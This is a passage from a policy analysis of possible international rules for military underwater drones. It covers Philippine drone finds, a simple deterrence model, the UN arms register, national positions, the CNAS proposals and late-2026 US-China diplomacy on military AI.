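The SIM card is probably the best clue, because a manufacturer would have little reason to give a foreign customer a Chinese one. But GMA News reported that the card contained no information beyond that last contact. The evidence as a whole makes a Chinese operator likely, but it doesn't show whether the operator was the navy, another agency or a research institute.

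The navy's spokesman, Rear Admiral Roy Vincent Trinidad, put the likelihood that China had deployed the drones at 55 to 80 per cent. The National Security Council's spokesman said investigators had "conclusively" established the drones' Chinese origin. The two statements are compatible because the council said only that China had "in all likelihood" deployed them. According to *Navy* (2025), a report by the Philippine news site INQUIRER.net, Trinidad also thought a mother ship had most likely dropped the drones, but he presented this as one of several possibilities.

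Some of the evidence was recorded less carefully. Police identified the fifth drone, marked HY-119, by searching the internet, and early reports put its length at about 6 feet (CBS News' *Suspected Chinese underwater spy drone found by fishermen*). A resolution in the Senate of the Philippines gives its length as 3.5 metres, almost twice as much. An accused government could use such a discrepancy to question the rest of the evidence. A code could prevent some of these disputes by asking the finder to record the drone's position, measurements and serial numbers, and list everyone who handled it.

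The Philippine findings also show a problem with the rule that a state must return a recovered drone unopened, because investigators would have had much less evidence without opening the hulls. The rule could apply only after a government had claimed the drone, since the claim would identify the owner. If nobody claimed the drone within, say, 30 days, the finder could examine it.

### When cheating pays

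A simple model can help sort the rules that exposure might enforce from those it probably could not. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose a state gains *G* by breaking a rule, and loses *C* if others identify it, through damaged relations, retaliation or lost trust. If *p* is the chance of being identified, the state does better by complying when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

With a gain of 10 and a cost of 50, the chance must exceed 10 ÷ 50, or 20 per cent.

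That figure is hard to reach for a submerged drone, because somebody must detect or recover it and then trace it to a state. If investigators could trace 80 per cent of the drones they recovered, the top of the Philippine navy's range, they would have to recover more than a quarter of all the drones that broke the rule. If they could trace 55 per cent, they would have to recover more than 36 per cent. This calculation stretches the navy's figures, which were its confidence about particular drones, not a success rate. Nobody outside the operating state knows how many drones were near the Philippines, but if there were 100 and investigators recovered five and traced four, the chance of a drone being traced would be 4 per cent.

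With the same gain and cost for every rule, rough guesses at the chance of being identified give these results:

| Provision | Guessed chance | Passes the 20% test? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer calls to the contact point | 95% | Yes |
| Return a drone after publicly admitting its capture | 90% | Yes |
| Do not attack in peacetime | 40% | Yes |
| Keep to a depth band in a closely monitored strait | 30% | Yes |
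| Do not open a recovered drone that its owner has claimed | 5% | No |
| Do not follow a submarine or foreign cable | 5% | No |
| Stay out of a foreign territorial sea when submerged | 4% | No |
| Have a named officer set a time limit on an attack | 1% | No |

The gain from breaking a rule will vary from rule to rule. A government that valued a secret attack at 30 instead of 10 would need to face a 60 per cent chance of exposure to be deterred, so the ban on peacetime attacks would fail as well. The marking rule needs less enforcement on routine surveys, because a navy that wants its drones back has a reason to mark them even if nobody checks.

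If a state cheats on ten trips, each with a 4 per cent chance of exposure, it has a 34 per cent chance of being exposed at least once. But it gains 10 from each trip, or 100 in total, while its expected loss is only 20.

The penalty for exposure depends on what the other government does with its evidence. After the Lombok find, analysts expected Indonesia to stay silent and use "quiet diplomacy", according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese drone exposes Indonesia's insufficient undersea capabilities* (2026). Indonesia may have good reasons to protect its relations with China. But if silence cut the penalty from 50 to 15, the chance of identification would have to exceed 67 per cent to deter the operating state. If the penalty fell below 10, even certain identification would not deter it.

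Mistaken accusations also weaken the incentive to comply. Suppose other governments would blame a state 25 per cent of the time if it cheated and 10 per cent of the time if it complied. Cheating would then raise the risk of blame by only 15 percentage points. If blame brings a loss of 50, the added risk is an expected loss of 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10 from cheating. Careful investigation therefore protects innocent states and gives every state more reason to comply.

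### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

Investigators who have identified a drone's model could narrow the list of suspects if they knew which states had bought it. The UN Register could provide some of that information, but its warship category leaves out most armed drones. Vessels under 500 tonnes count only if they can launch missiles with a range of at least 25 kilometres or torpedoes with a similar range.

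García García and colleagues found that most drones known to carry weapons weigh between 1 and 10 tonnes, and that their missiles have ranges under 11 kilometres. An exception is Turkey's Marlin, a surface drone that has fired a missile with a range of at least 40 kilometres. A light drone that only lays mines falls outside the category, however many it carries, because the range test covers only missiles and torpedoes. Australia's 3-tonne Ghost Shark would therefore fall outside it when used for minelaying.

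Their 2025 paper for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research sets out four remedies:

| Remedy | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Keep the thresholds, but ask states to say which reported vessels are uncrewed | Almost all armed drones would still fall below them |
| Lower the thresholds for all vessels | States would have to report small crewed patrol boats too |
| Add a subcategory for armed drones, with its own thresholds | States would have to agree on the thresholds |
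| Create a separate category for armed drones | States did not take this approach for aerial drones |

The subcategory looks the most workable. Governments added uncrewed aircraft to the combat aircraft category in 2016 and to the helicopter category in 2022. They lowered the general tonnage threshold in 2006, but only from 750 tonnes to 500. Including a 3-tonne drone that way would mean cutting the present figure by more than 99 per cent. Some governments may resist any expansion. In a United Nations transcript of a General Assembly committee meeting, one delegation says it is "skeptical" of attempts to widen the Register's scope, partly because others have used the Register for purposes such as defining arms embargoes.

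Even a wider Register would reveal little about the largest fleets, because states need not report weapons they build for themselves, and few do. The United States, China and Russia make most of their own drones. Reports could help investigators trace an exported drone if governments named the model, but many do not. The reports would not show where a drone was or what it was doing.

### Codes without inspection

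Inspectors could in principle examine drones in port, count them and look inside their payload bays. This would reveal little about the next mission, since a crew could change the software or payload after the inspectors left. CNAS reports that Chinese experts tend to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side, and that some believe the United States misused arms inspections to gain access to Soviet society. China tends to want trust before verification, whereas Western governments often hope that verification will create trust.

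CUES has no inspections either. Chinese warships have still come dangerously close to American ones since its adoption, but other meetings, such as the USS Fort Worth's in 2015, went smoothly. Most of the code's rules also protect the ship that follows them. In the model, the gain from cheating on such a rule is close to zero, unless a captain wants to drive the other ship away. If the gain were 1 and the loss from exposure 50, a 2 per cent chance of being identified would be enough to deter cheating. Some rules for drones are similar, since a navy gains little by letting its drone collide with a tanker or by leaving the emergency beacon off a drone it wants back.

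Agreements can also limit the harm when relations break down. India and China had agreed to restrict weapons along their disputed border before their troops clashed there in 2020. The troops fought with fists and clubs, and although some died, CNAS thinks the agreements may have prevented more deaths. This only partly supports an underwater code, because soldiers facing each other can see whether the other side has brought rifles.

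The comparison with CUES is weakest for rules that would stop a navy from doing something valuable out of sight, such as following submarines or surveying foreign cables. A navy might still obey these rules if its government wrote them into naval orders, since officers answer to their superiors whether or not foreigners are watching. But a rival could not tell whether the navy was complying. CNAS warns that violations of one part of an agreement can destroy trust in the rest, and a false suspicion could do the same. Negotiators could reduce that risk by putting the collision rules in a separate document, so that a dispute over a suspected spying mission would not end them too.

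## Which states might agree, and in what forum

Splitting a code into separate documents would also let a government join one part and refuse another, which would help because the states that operate underwater drones want different things from a code. None of the ten states surveyed at the start appears to have published a position on a code, so the judgements below about what each would accept are inferred from what it has signed, said and done.

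### The United States and China

The United States regularly surveys waters near other countries' coasts, so it would gain from rules on the immunity and return of drones. It also has the most to fear from other navies' drones. In testimony to Congress's commission on China, Horowitz called the stealth and striking power of American attack submarines unmatched, and said China's undersea programmes were an attempt to challenge that advantage. Horowitz thinks China cannot yet do so. But China could take the lead in fielding undersea systems, because its industry is less constrained and it is more willing to deploy imperfect ones.

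A rule that made drones turn away from submarines would protect American submarines near China more than it protected Chinese ones. A ban on drones waiting outside submarine bases would favour China. The two governments could in theory trade one rule for the other, but neither could check that the other was complying.

The Trump administration also has little enthusiasm for international rules in general. At the 2026 Shangri-La Dialogue, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth said the region needed "less Shangri-La, more ships, more subs", according to a June commentary from RSIS. In September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. But the administration offered in Geneva to negotiate a non-binding text on autonomous weapons. It would probably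 accept a short agreement between navies more readily than a global code.

China may have a reason to want encounters to stay dangerous. Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, argues in the CNAS report *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024) that China deliberately raises the perception of risk to discourage American operations near its coast. He adds that Chinese officials treat military hotlines as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. If he is right, a code that made encounters safer would deprive China of a way to discourage those operations. This is an American account of a rival, but the near-collisions of 2018 and 2023 are consistent with it.

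China's interest is different farther from home. Its drones in the Indian Ocean would benefit from the same protection that the United States wants for its gliders in the South China Sea. Chinese military doctrine also stresses "effective control" of a crisis, which includes avoiding an accidental war.

China's response will depend partly on who drafts the code. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, says in the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A draft from Singapore or China would probably have a better chance than an American one.

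### The other operating states and their neighbours

Russia has long made narrow safety agreements with rivals, including its updated agreement with Norway, which covers cable-steered underwater vehicles. It has also opposed most wider limits on autonomous weapons, and it values Poseidon highly. It could probably accept collision rules and contact points with particular neighbours, but not a global code that banned Poseidon.

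Australia, Britain and France have joined Singapore's principles on seabed infrastructure. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, answered Hegseth in Singapore by saying that "when the rules apply, smaller states have agency". But Australia has ordered dozens of Ghost Shark drones and plans to arm them with mines, so it would gain from rules that protected them on long peacetime trips but lose heavily if a code banned drones from carrying mines. Britain and France would welcome limits on drones near submarine bases.

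India has reasons to want rules for other countries' drones, especially Chinese ones in the Indian Ocean. When it ratified UNCLOS in 1995, it declared that foreign states may not hold military exercises in its exclusive economic zone without its consent. It would therefore prefer a code that restricted surveys in that zone, but the United States would reject such a code. India has not joined Singapore's principles or the American declaration on military AI. It may want to avoid commitments while it develops its own drones.

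The coastal states of Southeast Asia would gain the most from a code and give up the least. Their fishermen keep finding other countries' drones, and few of these states have large drones of their own to restrict. They would want marked drones, notice of drone operations and a number to call when one is found. They would object mainly to returning a drone unopened. However, a code they wrote without the states that operate the drones would restrain almost nobody.

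Ukraine and Iran are at war, so a peacetime code would offer them little now. Ukraine would sign only if the code did not restrict its one-way attack drones. It might later value rules on lost drones, because its economy depends on merchant shipping through the Black Sea. Iran would welcome a rule against submerged drones in foreign territorial waters, since American drones operate close to its coast. But in peacetime it would have to stop collecting those drones, a practice that brings it publicity and foreign technology.

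North Korea would gain almost nothing from a code. It claims to have a nuclear-armed underwater drone, votes against resolutions on autonomous weapons and distrusts inspections. The other states could probably start without it, because there is little evidence that its drones travel far from home.

### The CNAS plan

CNAS has published the most detailed plan. It begins with a gap in the 2014 US-China memorandum, which defines a military vessel by citing the UNCLOS article on warships and a paragraph of CUES. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped fund the CNAS work, points out in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that this definition seems to exclude uncrewed craft.

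According to Shugart, the memorandum says that neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent. The two governments could usefully extend this rule to underwater drones, which would forbid seizures like China's in 2016. The rule is stricter than the recovery clause suggested earlier, which would let a state pick up a foreign drone that was disabled or endangered shipping.

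CNAS wants the United States to proceed in three steps, each building on the one before:

| Step | Who acts | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The United States, alongside allies and partners that follow CUES | Apply CUES and the US-China memoranda to uncrewed craft; keep the right to suspend this at any time |
| Minimal measures | The United States and China, through their existing maritime talks | Add uncrewed craft to current agreements; follow international guidance as far as practicable; either side may suspend |
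| Fuller agreement | The United States and China | Share working radio frequencies; do not blind navigation sensors or disrupt control links; report a drone that is out of control; keep armed drones out of certain areas in a crisis; put no nuclear weapons on drones |

For the first step, CNAS suggests recruiting Australia, Canada, France, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea. Five of the nine have since joined Singapore's principles on seabed infrastructure, which is modest evidence that those five would sign something similar for drones. Shugart concedes that an American declaration might make China more suspicious.

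The CNAS plan also covers aircraft and surface craft, and parts of it fit underwater drones poorly. A drone at a depth of 50 metres can't use a shared radio frequency. The rule against blinding sensors would have to cover sonar. The duty to report a drone that is out of control fits better, although its owner may not learn of the problem for many hours.

The ban on nuclear-armed drones expressly covers undersea craft, and it is the only measure that neither side could suspend. But CNAS also says other states cannot readily verify whether drones carry nuclear weapons, so the ban fails CNAS's own test of verifiability. An expert told CNAS that the ban might also conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing whether a particular vessel carries nuclear weapons.

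### What the exercise found

CNAS tested its ideas in 2023 at a workshop in Washington. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, ran an exercise set in 2030. In the scenario, China holds live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands and harasses the Philippines. The United States sends a carrier group, and both sides fill the area with uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines. The participants included current and former American officials, military officers, diplomatic experts, academics and staff from AI companies. They split into groups and worked out how the crisis might develop, depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had already adopted.

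The main conclusion, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, was that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them. Shugart told the outlet that this would involve little sacrifice, because the United States would probably program its drones that way anyway. A public declaration would also put pressure on China, and fewer craft in the area would be unpredictable.

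A simple calculation supports the last point. Suppose two drones are on a collision course, and a correct turn by either is enough to prevent an accident. A drone that follows the rules turns correctly 90 per cent of the time, and one that does not, 60 per cent. If neither follows the rules, both fail to turn correctly in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, of encounters. This falls to 4 per cent if one follows them and 1 per cent if both do. One side acting alone would therefore achieve 12 of the possible 15 percentage points of improvement.

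These numbers are invented, and the calculation holds only if the other drone does not turn into the first one's path. It also applies only to rules that work even when just one side follows them. A transponder is useless if nobody sends the signal that triggers it, and a state's promise to return captured drones does not get its own drones back.

Shugart also writes that the workshop's scenario exercises suggest such measures may not work in a full crisis, when governments may want to use drones to put pressure on each other without risking lives. Both findings are the judgements of invited experts who worked through one scenario, so they are weak evidence about what governments would do. Founders Pledge reports that one participant believed the workshop had put more hours into the subject in a day than anyone had spent on it before. The participant may have exaggerated, but the remark suggests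 that these ideas have had little testing.

Participants also discussed a "shoot second" declaration, a state's promise that its armed autonomous craft would fire only if fired upon. Such a promise would be risky under water, because a drone might misidentify a nearby explosion or a collision as an attack. The peacetime rule suggested earlier avoids that problem by allowing a drone to use force only if a person orders it to do so after launch.

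### A Chinese view

In February 2026, Xidi Chen of the China Institute for Marine Affairs in Beijing and Lun Li of the People's Liberation Army's National Defense University published a Chinese article that approaches the subject from the opposite direction. It is useful evidence of what people in Chinese state institutions may say in public, though it is not a government statement.

*The implications of military unmanned maritime vehicles* (Chen and Li, 2026) argues that drones cause a "re-balance" of power at sea, letting small and medium-sized states narrow particular gaps with the great naval powers at low cost. It compares a Ukrainian attack boat costing about $250,000 with an American aircraft carrier costing $13 billion. Chen and Li do not expect drones to overturn the great powers' wider advantages, such as satellites and global command systems.

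Chen and Li want governments to clarify drones' legal status, help smaller states acquire the technology and keep it away from terrorists and pirates. They also want international law to restrict where military drones may go, what they may carry and how states may use them in combat. They suggest starting the debate about undisclosed surveys in the exclusive economic zone with the UNCLOS principles of peaceful use of the sea and due regard for the coastal state. They do not draft a code or give rules for an encounter between a drone and a submarine.

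This is close to China's established position on surveys, so the United States would probably reject it. The two sides agree on some things, though. CNAS and the Chinese article both raise concerns about collisions and loss of control, and both predict that the IMO's rules for civilian ships will influence military practice.

Chen and Li also report that China's maritime laws appear to count underwater drones as ships, and that foreign drones must report to the authorities when they enter its territorial sea. This could create a problem for China, because the owner of a drone that counts as a ship has a stronger claim to immunity and to innocent passage on the surface.

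Parts of the article show why a navy might prefer no rules. It describes placing swarms of drones near important straits, possibly disguised as civilian craft, and using drones in a crisis to test a rival's political limits. Rules on marking and identification would make both harder.

### Choosing a forum

The available forums differ in who belongs, how they decide and what they have produced:

| Forum | Operating states inside | How it decides | Record |
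|---|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific Naval Symposium | The United States, China, Russia, Australia and France; India observes | In practice, by broad agreement that includes the major navies | CUES in 2014; no underwater version |
| Indian Ocean Naval Symposium | India, Iran, Australia, Britain and France; China and Russia observe | Consensus | Guidelines on disaster relief; no code for drones |
| International Maritime Organization | All ten | Usually consensus, though members can vote | Collision rules; code for autonomous cargo ships |
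| United Nations | All ten | Majority in the General Assembly; consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons | Large votes for resolutions; no binding rules on such weapons |
| Direct talks | Two at a time | Both must agree | INCSEA; the US-China memoranda |

The Western Pacific Naval Symposium has the best combination of members and experience. Naval officers run it, the United States and China belong, and most of Southeast Asia's coastal states take part. CNAS recommends developing rules there first and then adapting them for a US-China agreement, as the two governments did with CUES. According to CNAS, China also prefers multilateral to bilateral verification, although the symposium has never had a verification system. Its main drawback is that the underwater code has made little progress there in a decade.

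India launched the Indian Ocean Naval Symposium in 2008, and both India and Iran are full members. The United States is not a full member and China is only an observer, so a text written there could not settle much between those two countries. It could help the region's navies exchange contact points or agree on how to report a drone found adrift.

The IMO could handle a smaller part of the work through its collision regulations, which cover warships. Shugart points out that those regulations need changes for uncrewed vessels in general, including their lights, sound signals and the responsibilities of remote operators. The regulations could include a standard light for surfaced drones without any discussion of military missions. The work would be slow. In early 2024, CNAS expected the IMO's voluntary code for autonomous ships in 2025 and a binding one in force in 2028. The IMO adopted the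 voluntary code in 2026 and now aims to have the binding one in force in 2032.

The UN General Assembly could adopt a resolution on underwater drones by majority vote, even if the states that operate them objected. The resolution would show what most governments wanted. But coastal states outnumber the operators, and many would probably press for limits on military surveys. The United States would then vote against it, as it has on autonomous weapons.

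Direct talks between two governments are quickest when both want an agreement. But either government can veto a deal, and the talks leave out the neighbours whose waters the drones pass through.

Singapore's infrastructure principles offer another route because, according to the RSIS commentary, they do not formally exclude China. But China has not sent its defence minister to the Shangri-La Dialogue for two years running, and a code that started there would need the symposium or direct talks to bring in the two largest navies.

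### The diplomacy of late 2026

The United States and China have recently begun to talk about AI again. An earlier attempt in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Los Angeles Times, citing people who attended, reported that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls.

During President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely. This match is good evidence of a real commitment, but the quoted wording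 does not define an incident.

Analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to handle incidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. The channel was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

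A collision caused by a drone's software could count as an AI incident if the two governments defined it that way, but neither has said it would. A separate agreement between the Chinese and US militaries may be more relevant. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis*, 2026), Chinese state television reported in September that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. They could use such a link to deal with a captured or missing drone. It is unclear whether they have signed the memorandum or whether it mentions drones.

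Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays an account from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning the military.

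The United States and China were more precise in 2024, when the White House and the Chinese government both stated in writing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons (Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). The 2026 statement covers more decisions, but the evidence for it is weaker. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

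Even a firm version of the Shenzhen agreement might let both navies operate underwater drones as they do now and still claim to comply. A drone that follows a submarine or lays a few mines is probably not taking a "major" military action, and an officer who approves a mission before launch could count as the human involved.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain wants the G20 countries to sign at a summit in November 2027 (AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026)). 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four proposed guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and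 stay out of the wrong hands.

None of the four mentions weapons or naval drones. The first would be very hard to meet with a drone that nobody can contact for 12 hours, so navies would probably ask for a military exemption if anyone tried to apply it to them. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, but not Ukraine, Iran or North Korea. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. After Shenzhen, however, he spoke of working with Xi on "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports, so American policy may still be changing.

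### Would any of this overcome the objections?

A code probably could not govern covert missions, because navies buy underwater drones for their stealth and no navy will announce where its hidden drones are. This is a serious limit, since those missions are the most alarming. But rules on warnings, contact points and return would require navies to reveal very little, because they apply mainly after a drone has broken down and floated to the surface, where it is no longer hidden.

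The current wars make a universal code unlikely for now, but they do not prevent one between the United States and China. The United States and the Soviet Union signed INCSEA, an agreement on naval safety, about two weeks after American aircraft had mined North Vietnam's main port with Soviet cargo ships inside. That war divided the two governments, but they were not fighting each other, unlike Russia and Ukraine now or the United States and Iran this year.

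A leading navy might also prefer to wait, since rules could limit its advantage. It is hard to say which navy leads, because the United States has the better submarines and the longest experience with small drones, while China has the larger programme for very large ones. Each could believe that waiting would help it. However, the RSIS commentary argues that a power that stays out while others build a framework must later accept rules it did not write. CUES is a counterexample, because China held out in 2012 and joined two years later on terms it could accept. A large navy can probably wait without having to accept such rules as long as the others need its signature.

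*AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that some top American officials question whether anyone could enforce or verify an AI agreement with China. Their doubt is a strong argument against a ban on using drones to trail submarines, but a weak one against a contact point, because a government finds out whether the other side answers each time it calls.

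The case for a code depends most on whether both sides fear an accident enough to act. CNAS acknowledges that few major wars have started by accident, but it thinks the risk between the United States and China is growing because each would have strong reasons to strike first if it believed an attack had begun. INCSEA, the Cold War precedent, followed years of collisions and a fatal crash. No publicly known collision with an underwater drone appears to have killed anyone, so governments feel less pressure to agree. INCSEA also left out submerged submarines, which makes it a narrower precedent than its admirers suggest.

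Governments might be more willing to agree on a code after a serious accident, but they would then have little time to draft one. Shugart told Breaking Defense that even if China is of little help now, it may be worth the effort to "set aside some concrete proposals for a better time".
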